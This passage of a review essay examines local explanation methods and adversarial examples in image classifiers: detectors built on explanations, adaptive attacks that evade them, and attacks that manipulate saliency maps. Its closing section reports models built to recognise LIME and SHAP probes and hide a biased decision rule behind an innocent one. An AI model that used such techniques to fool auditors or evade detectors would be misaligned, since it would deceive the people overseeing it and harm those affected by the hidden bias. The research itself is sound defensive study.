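| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from having a second chance to think. Even so, almost every student ended up with the right answer, and the explanation could be stated in one word.

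This failure differs from an adversarial example because nobody altered the photographs, and the misleading cue was large, visible and easy to name. Someone who knows about the snow can predict the classifier's next mistake and correct the problem by training it on more photographs of huskies in snow. Knowing which pixels an attacker changed in the panda picture would not help in the same way.

### Discrimination, medicine, funding and law

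Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar problem with more serious consequences. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy at test time was only 82%. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

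Helping doctors judge a model's predictions was another reason for local explanation that did not depend on attackers. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose computer predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so the doctor can compare these reasons with what she knows. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists trust, fairness, privacy and debugging as the benefits of explanations, without mentioning attacks.

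Government funding helped the field grow after its main methods had begun to appear. In August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI, which aimed to help people understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. LIME had appeared six months earlier, with some funding from a different DARPA programme. In 2019 the agency announced another programme, GARD, to protect machine learning against deception. DARPA therefore treated explanation and adversarial attacks as separate problems, at least in its funding.

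European data protection law also created demand for explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A non-binding passage also mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision, but legal scholars disagree about whether the regulation creates that right. The passage gives refused credit applications and automated recruitment as examples of automated decisions. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation even if nobody has manipulated the application.

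### Defences that did not require explanations

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, proposed two ways to change the network. We might have expected them to turn to explanation instead if adversarial examples had been the main reason for studying it. One of their proposals was an early form of adversarial training, which mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of unaltered MNIST test digits, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% when they added dropout. This gain in ordinary accuracy came only when they also attacked the inner layers.

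Their other proposal was to limit how much each layer can magnify a change to its input. If layer k can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L_k, the whole network can stretch it by at most

L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

A small enough L guarantees that no tiny perturbation can change the label of an image that is well inside its class. For AlexNet, the researchers calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers. Their product, about 790,000, is far too large to guarantee anything. A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the layers may never all reach their limits on the same input. The researchers suggested penalising these bounds during training.

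Later work on adversarial training and certified defences had the same two aims. A defender can measure robust accuracy or prove a bound without knowing why any particular picture gets the wrong label. Detecting adversarial examples does not require this knowledge either, so all three main responses to them could develop without local explanations.

### Research that joined the two subjects

Some researchers did connect adversarial examples with the need to understand models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) mentioned adversarial images as mistakes that a person would not make. This was one illustration in a longer discussion of why people want interpretable models, which also covered trust, causality and fairness. The essay was widely read, and Selvaraju and colleagues cite it in their introduction, so adversarial examples may have indirectly strengthened the general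 case for interpretability.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Dong and colleagues, focused on the connection between adversarial examples and interpretability. Earlier studies had suggested that some neurons detect particular objects or their parts. Dong's team found that adversarial images could look like the originals but produce very different internal representations, and concluded that the neurons were not truly detecting objects. They then trained networks to represent original and attacked images more consistently, so that users could trace an error back to the neurons that influenced it.

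Tomsett and colleagues argued in *Why the Failure?* (2018) that insights into adversarial examples can help with interpretability and vice versa. They were concerned with military uses, where commanders have to justify their decisions and an enemy may try to deceive the system.

In *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation* (2018), Liu, Yang and Hu used explanations to defend models in applications such as catching spammers. Their method explains individual predictions to identify which features an attacker would be likely to change, creates examples with those changes, and trains the model on them. They were applying an existing idea, local explanation, to adversarial training.

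Reviews soon covered both subjects. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) discusses attacks, defences and interretability alongside verification and testing. This shows that the topics had become parts of the same larger problem, but it doesn't show that one grew out of another. For example, the survey explains integrated gradients through the method's axioms and doesn't present it as an answer to attacks. Liu returned to the subject in a 2020 review with Du and colleagues, which examines attacks and defences from the viewpoint of interpretation.

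Adversarial examples more clearly influenced counterfactual explanation, which offers a nearby input that would have received a different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £5,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and pointed out that researchers were already computing similar changes, called adversarial perturbations. Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output. But Wachter and her colleagues had a legal motive, which was to help people understand and contest automated decisions under the new European rules.

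### A cause of one strand

The record contradicts the claim that adversarial examples gave rise to local explanation as a field. Explanations of single predictions predate adversarial examples, and the main methods that followed had other stated purposes. Adversarial examples may plausibly have increased the demand for explanations by making people more suspicious of neural networks, but this is hard to test because spurious cues, biased data and the networks' complexity were also reasons for suspicion at the time.

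There is good evidence that adversarial examples led to one strand of research, which emerged around 2017. Researchers in this strand use explanations to study attacks, and they also use attacks to study the inside of a network. That work would make little sense without adversarial examples, but the rest of the field could have developed much as it did without them. By the end of 2013, researchers already had gradient explanations, game-theoretic attributions and maps made by covering parts of a picture. They would still have needed to find out why a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf.

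## Do explanations reveal the attack?

Ribeiro's team could check LIME's explanation of the husky because they had deliberately introduced snow as a misleading cue. Adversarial examples allow a similar check because the attacker knows which pixels changed and that the change caused the wrong label. Researchers can therefore test whether an explanation of that label points to those pixels.

### Perturbations in one region

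Most attacks change every pixel, so there is no particular region for an explanation to highlight. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) confined each perturbation to one region. They used 112 photographs they had taken themselves, so the classifier, Google's Inception v3, could not have seen them in training. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour, and the researchers attacked up to ten of the largest, one at a time, always aiming for the label "wolf spider". This produced 608 adversarial examples, including a picture of flowers that the network labelled "wolf spider" after changes to a single blossom. Because the researchers attacked different regions of the same photograph, an explanation method could not succeed by always highlighting the most prominent object.

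They compared LIME with two gradient methods: a plain saliency map and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. LIME highlighted its 1 to 20 most influential patches, and each gradient method could highlight as many pixels as those patches contained. They scored each explanation with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pixels in both the explanation and the attacked region, divided by the number in either. If each covers 1,000 pixels and 500 are in both, the score is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

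For each adversarial example, the researchers ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3. LIME's average rank was 1.36, guided backpropagation's was 2.06 and the saliency map's was 2.58. It is odd that the saliency map, which is the plain gradient, did worst, since the attack itself follows gradients. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that all three methods find a substantial part of the attacked region and clearly outperform random pixels. However, the average ranks show that LIME usually won, but not how much of the region it found, and the researchers plotted the actual overlap for just one picture. The test may also have favoured LIME, because both its explanations and the attacked regions consist of connected patches.

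### Which parts of the perturbation matter

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, designed a test that they considered fairer to gradient methods. They divided each input into segments and averaged the size of a gradient method's attributions within each one, so that every method ranked the same segments. They also let the attack change the whole input. The test had four steps:

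1. Attack an input until its label changes.
2. Explain the wrong label and note the three most important segments.
3. Go back to the original input and add the perturbation in those three segments only.
4. Check whether the label changes again.

The label-flip rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. This is a test of faithfulness because it concerns what affected the network, although the paper's title refers to plausibility.

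The first experiments used a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of music. It receives the sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment, which the researchers cut into 20 rectangles. With the three rectangles LIME chose, the label-flip rate was 32% for excerpts with singing and 41% for those without. It approached 100% only with almost all 20 rectangles. Choosing the rectangles where the perturbation was strongest gave a higher rate for nearly every number of rectangles. That method requires the original recording, but it shows that a few rectangles were often enough to change the label and that LIME had missed them.

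The researchers then tested 13 explanation methods on five image classifiers, using about 5,000 photographs. These are the label-flip rates for the four main methods, with about 11 irregular segments per picture:

| Classifier | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Saliency map | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
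| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

The other nine methods were smoothed versions of the gradient methods, which combined results from 25 noisy copies of the picture. Smoothing helped in some cases and hurt in others, and none of the nine beat LIME on any classifier. When the researchers cut the pictures into 16 squares instead of irregular segments, the rates for Inception v3 fell to 13–15% for all four main methods. Part of that drop may come from the smaller area, since three squares cover 19% of a picture and three irregular segments about 27%.

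For images, most methods did about as well as choosing the segments with the strongest perturbation, or slightly better. Choosing segments this way may be less useful for images than for audio. The image attack limits the change to each pixel, so many pixels probably change by similar amounts, and a segment would then rank highly mainly because it is large.

A low label-flip rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. If the effect of a perturbation is spread evenly, as in the classifier with 1,000 equal weights, no three segments are enough to change the label, and even a perfect explanation would fail the test. Hoedt's team therefore ran a second test in which they knew that a few segments were enough. They kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five segments where it was strongest, and used only the inputs whose label still changed. They checked whether the explanations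 found those segments.

When one segment of an audio excerpt was altered, LIME found it in fewer than half of 52 excerpts. When one segment of a photograph was altered, every method missed it in most cases. With three or five altered segments, the methods usually found some but rarely all. A random guess would find a single altered segment about one time in 20 for audio and one in 11 or 16 for images, so the explanations may still contain some information. But someone with only one mislabelled picture could not rely on them. Hoedt and colleagues regard their results as counterexamples to the claim by LIME's inventors that it can faithfully explain any classifier's predictions.

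The counterexamples are less decisive than they appear, because an explanation can miss the altered region and still be faithful. Suppose the leaves behind a flower contribute 3 to the logit for "wolf spider", and the flower contributes nothing. The logit for "flower" is 4, so the network is right. An attack on the flower makes the flower contribute 2 to "wolf spider", which raises that logit to 5 and changes the label. A faithful map of the support for "wolf spider" should credit the leaves more than the flower, even though the attack didn't change the leaves. Göpfert's team also acknowledged that pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to the wrong label.

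The tests check whether an explanation shows why the label changed, but most of the methods explain why the score is higher than it would be for a blank or partly hidden picture. Using the unaltered picture as the baseline would explain the change in label, but users rarely have that picture.

### Maps that still show the true object

A result from Selvaraju's team sounds more encouraging. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and gave "tiger cat" and "boxer" probabilities close to zero. Grad-CAM's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the two animals correctly.

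Grad-CAM can still locate the animals in a picture classified as "airliner" because it uses a class's logit rather than its probability. When the logit for "airliner" is very high, softmax makes the probability of "tiger cat" tiny, but patterns in the late layer can still raise the "tiger cat" logit. The maps show that the attack did not erase the evidence for the animals. They don't explain why the model predicted "airliner", and a user would have to suspect there was a cat in the picture before asking for a map of one.

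Fong and Vedaldi explained the wrong label by computing a deletion mask for it. When they applied the masks to 5,000 attacked images, the network's label for the unaltered image returned to first place about 41% of the time. This suggests that the masks often removed something the attack depended on. But the masks delete by blurring, which can destroy a finely calculated perturbation wherever it is applied. Showing that the masks covered the right place would require comparing them with equally large blurs elsewhere in the image.

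Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, recovered the original label much more consistently. Their method, RelEx, gives each pixel a number m between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep), and multiplies the picture x by the resulting map. To find the map, it makes noisy copies of the picture and minimises

−average log f(m · x) + λ₁ · Σm − λ₂ · average log(1 − f((1 − m) · x)),

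where f is the probability of the class it is explaining. The first term favours maps that preserve the class, the second keeps them small, and the third penalises evidence for the class in the hidden part. Lim's team expected the noisy copies to steer the search away from features that a slight perturbation would destroy.

In a test comparing RelEx with other explanation methods, researchers attacked 4,000 photographs, multiplied each attacked picture by its explanation map, and gave the result back to ResNet-50. With RelEx, the network returned to the original label even under the largest perturbations. Other methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, did much worse even under the smallest. The researchers also calculated a relevance score, which is high if the network still predicts the class from the highlighted pixels alone but not when they are removed. At the smallest perturbation,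 RelEx scored 0.94, while the best of the other methods scored 0.18.

This is weaker evidence about the attack than it seems. In the paper's definitions, f is the probability of the original class, so the search for a map starts with the correct answer. Someone who has only the label "gibbon" can't use this method to recover "panda", because they don't know which class to search for.

In another experiment, Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class and computed maps for all ten classes. Each map raised the probability of its class to nearly 100%, for both natural and attacked pictures. They concluded that RelEx can extract an explanation for a class as long as the picture contains relevant evidence. But photographs of one kind of object are unlikely to contain good evidence for nine others. The search may instead have found patterns of hidden pixels that fool the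 network. Fong and Vedaldi restricted their masks to a coarse, smooth grid because of this problem, whereas RelEx has much more freedom because it sets a value for every pixel. The relevance score can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it is based on the same changes in probability that the search is designed to produce.

A map that highlights the true object can therefore hide the error. If a map for "gibbon" highlights the altered panda's face, a viewer may conclude that the network used a sensible part of the image and merely confused two animals. The map could even be accurate, if the perturbation had most of its effect there, but it shows only which area led the network to the label, not what in that area did so. In the husky picture, people could see that the highlighted area contained snow. A perfect map of Göpfert's flower picture would outline the blossom, but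 people looking there would not see what led the network to its label.

### Detecting attacks from unusual explanations

A program might recognise that the explanation of an attacked image is unusual even if a person can't interpret it. Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks looked abnormal for attacked images, and a classifier trained on the masks distinguished attacked from natural images with 93.6% accuracy. They tested this on only one kind of attack, which was not designed to produce normal-looking masks.

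In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) used SHAP values to detect attacks. They expected a network to rely more on non-robust features when classifying attacked images, and thought that this would show up in how much each neuron contributed to the output. For a CIFAR-10 network, they calculated how much each of 64 neurons in a late layer contributed to each of the ten classes, and gave these 640 numbers to a second network, which served as the detector. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random natural one, was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It was about the same for kinds of attack that the detector had not seen in training.

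One example comes close to explaining a wrong label. Fidel and colleagues took a picture of a car that an attack had made the network label "cat", and plotted its 640 numbers as a grid. Normal cars had five distinctive rows in their grids, and normal cats had a characteristic cluster. The attacked car's grid kept two of the five rows and gained part of the cluster. The researchers suggested that the two remaining rows came from robust features of cars, and that the lost rows and the gained part of the cluster came from non-robust features. They called this speculation. The grid also doesn't show what the neurons respond to, so a person would learn that the network had found something typical of cats, but not what it was.

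Fidel and colleagues took their SHAP detector's success on unfamiliar attacks as a sign that it had captured an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner had found no such property in ten earlier detectors, and none of the attacks used to test the SHAP detector were designed to evade it. Fidel and colleagues left that test to future work and said it would be difficult because SHAP values do not provide a gradient for an attacker to follow. The lack of a gradient may slow an attacker down, but it is not evidence that the detector cannot be evaded.

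*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a detector designed to give evidence that people can look at. At each layer of the network, the method finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the new picture. If a picture of a panda is altered so that the network labels it a school bus, its neighbours might be pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones. The method counts the neighbours whose labels disagree with the prediction and compares this count with those for images held back from training. If only two in 100 of those images have at least as many disagreeing neighbours, the prediction's credibility is 2%, and the system can reject it.

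Average credibility was below 10% on natural pictures unlike anything in the training data, while an ordinary network's confidence in its own predictions was 20% to 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also reported that attacked images had low credibility. The adaptive attacks they tested often had to change what the picture showed in order to succeed, though some may have succeeded without doing so, and a stronger attack might have needed smaller changes. The neighbours are real photographs that anyone can recognise, and they can show at which layer the panda began to resemble buses, but not what in the perturbation caused the resemblance.

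### An adaptive test of ML-LOO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used the simplest kind of attribution. They set one input value to zero, recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell, and repeated this for every value in the image. They measured the spread of these attributions by the interquartile range, which is the width of the range containing the middle half of them. The spread was larger for attacked images than for natural ones. They conjectured that an attack tends to push an image into an unstable region, where small changes have large effects.

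This works mainly for attacked images close to the boundary between classes. If the attacker moves an image further, until the network is very confident in the wrong label, the attributions for the output no longer reveal the attack. The researchers therefore also calculated attributions for neurons in the middle layers, which still showed signs of uncertainty. The combined detector caught over 95% of adversarial examples from most standard attacks while wrongly flagging 10% of natural images. It did less well on a mix of attacks with different confidence levels, catching 59% on CIFAR-10 at the same false positive rate, though this was still more than any of the three detectors they compared it with. Detection is also slow, because each attribution needs its own run of the network.

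Unlike Fidel's team, Yang and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They set it to flag 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images and measured how often an altered image fooled both the classifier and the detector:

| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.31 |
| Output attributions only | 93% | 0.43 |
| Several layers, standard deviation | 52% | 1.23 |
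| Several layers, interquartile range | 36% | 1.07 |

The simplest version offered almost no protection. The final version stopped the attack on 64% of images and more than tripled the size of the successful perturbations, to an L2 distance of 1.07. That is still small for a CIFAR-10 image, and about the same as the distance at which Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector.

The 36% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The interquartile range is harder to attack with gradients than the standard deviation, so the final version may have done better because the attack suited it less well. A better-suited attack might succeed more often, as Carlini and Wagner's second attempt did against the dropout detector. Even so, we learn more about a detector's security from an adaptive test in which it misses about a third of attacks than from a fixed test in which it catches 95%.

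### The dispute over attribute-steered detection

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, started from the idea that networks recognise ordinary faces by features such as eyes and noses, while their errors on attacked faces have no such basis. They developed a detector for VGG-Face, a network that identifies people in photographs. It depends on finding the neurons that respond to each part of the face:

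1. Replace the nose in one photograph with other people's noses, and note which neurons change most.
2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and note which neurons change least.
3. Keep the neurons that appear in both lists, and do the same for the mouth and each eye.

Each part of the face had fewer than 20 such neurons in each layer, and the layers contained between 64 and 4,096 neurons. The system compares the original network with a copy that strengthens these neurons and weakens others with high activations. It rejects the photograph if the two networks classify it as different people.

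Tao and colleagues reported that the detector caught 94% of attacked faces across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of natural ones. A leading detector of the time caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%. Their own comparisons give some reason to doubt that understandable features were responsible. Weakening the other neurons alone caught 71% to 99% of attacks, depending on the kind. Strengthening the face neurons alone caught 8% to 19% of the attacks that added a patch or glasses. Much of the detector's success may therefore have come from disturbing the network, which many other detectors also do.

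The abstract of Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) is one word, "No." With a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, he altered every face he tried so that it got past the detector, which flagged natural photographs more often than these altered ones. His attack targeted only the original network and ignored the detector. He expected an adaptive attack, which would take the detector into account, to be just as successful and much more efficient.

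Despite the 0% figure, the detector rejected most of the altered images, since Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts per face to get one past it. How well this protects a system depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In a white-box setting, attackers can run the detector on their own computers and submit only an image that passes.

A later report, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), argued that the detector's performance depends heavily on its settings and that it can catch Carlini's attack with a different choice. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, made the same argument in more detail. Despite its title, their paper re-tests Tao's detector and does not propose a new one. They focused on a setting called β, which controls how much the detector strengthens the face neurons. At the default value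 of 60, they could not reproduce the published detection rates. They matched every rate exactly by choosing a different β for each attack:

| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
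| Single-step | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Multi-step | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye infer that Tao's team adjusted β to get their results. The exact matches are some evidence for this, but anyone who tried enough values could probably match most published rates. Either way, a defender could not choose β like this without knowing which attack was coming.

To test Carlini's conclusion, Ma and Ye generated 6,705 altered faces with the same kind of attack and lowered β to 5. The detector then flagged all 1,320 faces that had fooled the original network, including three that it had missed at the default setting. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 faces that the original network still identified correctly.

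The formula for β explains why this happens. A face neuron with activation v is multiplied by

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ)),

where min is the lowest activation and σ is the standard deviation. If v is two standard deviations above the minimum, β = 60 multiplies it by about 1.18, and β = 5 multiplies it by about 1.48. With changes that large, the second network disagrees with the first about almost every face. The perfect detection rate is therefore no answer to Carlini, since a detector that rejected every photograph would achieve it too.

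Ma and Ye call for evaluations that report both false positives and false negatives. They wrongly criticise Tao's team for testing only on adversarial examples, since Tao's team also reported false positive rates on two collections of natural faces. Ma and Ye also found that the results varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network, but they show only four to six faces for each combination.

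Their paper does not include an adaptive test either. They reused Carlini's approach, in which the attacker ignores the detector, and did not try to evade the detector at its new settings. For future work, they suggest using explanations to find the understandable features that lead networks to wrong predictions, although Tao's detector assumes that an attacked face has no such features.

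## Can the explanation itself be manipulated?

A detector that looks for unusual explanations works only if the attacker leaves the explanation alone. But attackers can also target the explanation, in at least three ways:

| What the attacker changes | What the model does | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Gives the same label as before | A different reason |
| The input | Gives a wrong label | Much the same as for the original input |
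| The model | Decides on objectionable grounds | An innocent reason |

Only an input that gets a wrong label is an adversarial example, but someone who relies on the explanation has to worry about all three.

### The same label with a different explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced attacks that change the explanation without changing the label in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes a score back through the network relative to a reference input. The labels never changed and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps did change. For a picture of a trailer truck under a cloud, all three methods highlighted the cloud after the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues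 worried that a doctor might use such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

Random noise also affected the maps. When the researchers randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by eight steps, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the map changed little. The ranking of individual pixels therefore means very little, while the highlighted region usually survives noise but not a deliberate attack.

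They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training examples that affected it most. After the attack, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average. For one sunflower image, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became more confident in the label "sunflower".

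Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose what the manipulated explanation map shows. They altered a picture of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat picture, and made another map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted labels all stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

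### Why a gradient can turn so quickly

A function of two pixels, x and y, shows how the explanation can change so much when the output hardly does:

f(x, y) = x + 0.01 · sin(500y)

In the score x + 0.01 sin(500y), the second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, so the score is almost entirely x. But the gradient is (1, 5 cos(500y)). At y = 0 it is (1, 5), and a saliency map would show y as five times as important as x. Increasing y to 0.00314, less than one step out of 255, raises the score by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to (1, 0), so y appears not to matter.

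The gradient is at right angles to the contour, the line along which the score stays constant. In this example the contours are nearly straight lines with tiny, steep ripples, so the gradient swings back and forth along them. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the contour's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. A ReLU network's contours consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

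A purely linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so changing the input doesn't change its saliency map, and an attack on the explanation requires some non-linearity. Goodfellow's linear classifier for 3s and 7s was easy to fool, but its gradient would have stayed the same throughout the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when a model is non-linear, having many input features makes the attack on the explanation stronger, because many small changes add up, as they do in attacks on the label. They also found that in deep networks, the direction that disturbs the explanation most can be at right angles to the one that changes the score most, so an attacker can change the map without affecting the label.

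Integrated gradients was the hardest of their three methods to attack, probably in part because it averages gradients over a long path. In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives x its full value and y at most 0.01 in either direction.

### Measuring stability

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, proposes a measure of how sharply an explanation can change near an input. If e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, the measure is

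L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over every x′ within a small distance of x.

Between the two points in the example, the gradient changes by 5 over a distance of 0.00314, so L is at least 1,590. For the gradient of a linear model, L is 0.

The researchers could only estimate L by searching for bad cases. They found two nearly identical photographs of a bull mastiff whose saliency maps looked very different. A network had labelled both correctly, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient methods, even though the search tried only 40 nearby inputs for them and 200 for the others. LIME was especially unstable on MNIST digits. Its random sampling may cause some of this instability.

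Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that no single value of L is ideal for every purpose. Comparisons between methods also need care, because doubling all of a method's attributions doubles L without making the explanation noticeably less stable to a user.

### An attack without access to the network

The attacks by Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's groups need the network's weights and many steps. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a single-step attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations, plus a collection of other images. If the network labels a picture "dog" and ranks "cat" second, the attacker finds another picture that the network confidently labels "cat". The attacker then faintly blends the parts of the cat picture that the explanation rates most highly into the dog picture.

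The researchers measured how much the explanation changed by adding up the differences at every pixel and dividing by the size of the original explanation. The result can exceed 100%, since it counts both what disappears from the map and what appears. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, when the blend was 3% cat and 97% dog. The noise affected a comparable amount of the image:

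| Share of the cat's positive features | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, attack | Vision transformer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

In every test, the network's confidence changed by less than two percentage points on average. The attack clearly works on the vision transformer, but on ResNet-18 it is barely better than random noise at 10% and worse at 1%. The measure also doesn't show whether the highlighted area moved to another object or the map just became grainier. Pesce and colleagues judged visibility with an automatic score of similarity to the original images, and the attacked images scored somewhat lower than the noisy ones. The experiment shows that an attacker with very little access can disturb explanations, but not that the attacker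 can choose what they show.

### A wrong label with a normal explanation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attacked the label and the explanation together. For each of two networks, they took 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly and tried to alter each one so that it received a randomly chosen wrong label but kept a similar explanation map. They tested four kinds of explanation: saliency maps, deletion masks, class activation maps (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), and maps from a second network trained to produce them. The attacker had full access to the classifier and the explanation method.

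The attack produced the chosen label at least 96% of the time, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack. The researchers measured the overlap between maps with the Jaccard index, as Göpfert's team did. For deletion masks, the average overlap with the original map was 0.65, compared with 0.21 after an ordinary attack. For maps drawn by the second network, the figures were 0.93 and 0.29. The attack also worked on a competition-winning model that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven diseases, with an overlap above 0.62 for every method. A doctor who checked whether the model had relied on the right part of the skin would have had little reason to doubt the wrong diagnosis.

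An attacker can even choose the label and the map almost independently. When Zhang and colleagues aimed for a random wrong label and a map highlighting a random rectangle or circle, they got the label at least 99% of the time, and the maps closely resembled the chosen shapes. Saliency maps were the hardest to control. The researchers suggest this is because both the saliency map and the attack on the label use the gradient, so it is difficult to change the label without changing the gradient.

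One proposed reason the attack succeeds is that each explanation method describes only one aspect of what the network does, which leaves a gap between the classifier and its explanation. A heat map, for example, shows only where the evidence is, so an attacker can change the evidence without changing its location.

Integrated gradients offers some protection in principle. If the original picture is the baseline and an attack raises the score by 1, the absolute values of the attributions must add up to at least 1. But even a user who has the original may not notice them. If the attack spreads this increase evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each gets an attribution of about 0.000007, too small to see on a map.

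The same image can also evade other checks. Feature squeezing detects adversarial images by comparing the network's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy, such as a blurred one. With blurring, it caught 98.6% of the images made to fool deletion masks. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade it, the detector caught 16.5%, while the overlap with the original map fell only from 0.65 to 0.61.

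*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) presents a joint attack that works without the network's weights or gradients. The attack targeted class activation maps, and the maps for the attacked images again closely resembled those for the original images.

### Models built to hide their reasons

The company that builds a model may want to mislead people about it. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this because they query the model on artificial inputs. For a table of personal records, LIME adds random noise to each value and SHAP replaces some values with typical ones. This can produce unrealistic records, such as a very young defendant with decades of convictions. A company can build a model that detects these records and gives unobjectionable outputs for them, so the explanation doesn't show how the model treats real people.

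Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Sameer Singh, built such models in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They started with a classifier that used only a sensitive feature, such as a defendant's race, and trained a second classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. The combined model applied the biased classifier to records that looked real, and a harmless rule based on a decoy feature to all others.

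They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The sensitive features were race for the defendants, racial composition for the communities and gender for the loan applicants. With one decoy feature, these were the results on records held back from training:

| Data | LIME ranked the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first | Model built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule |
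|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME still gave the same output as the biased rule on every real record. In one explanation, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the weight for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42.

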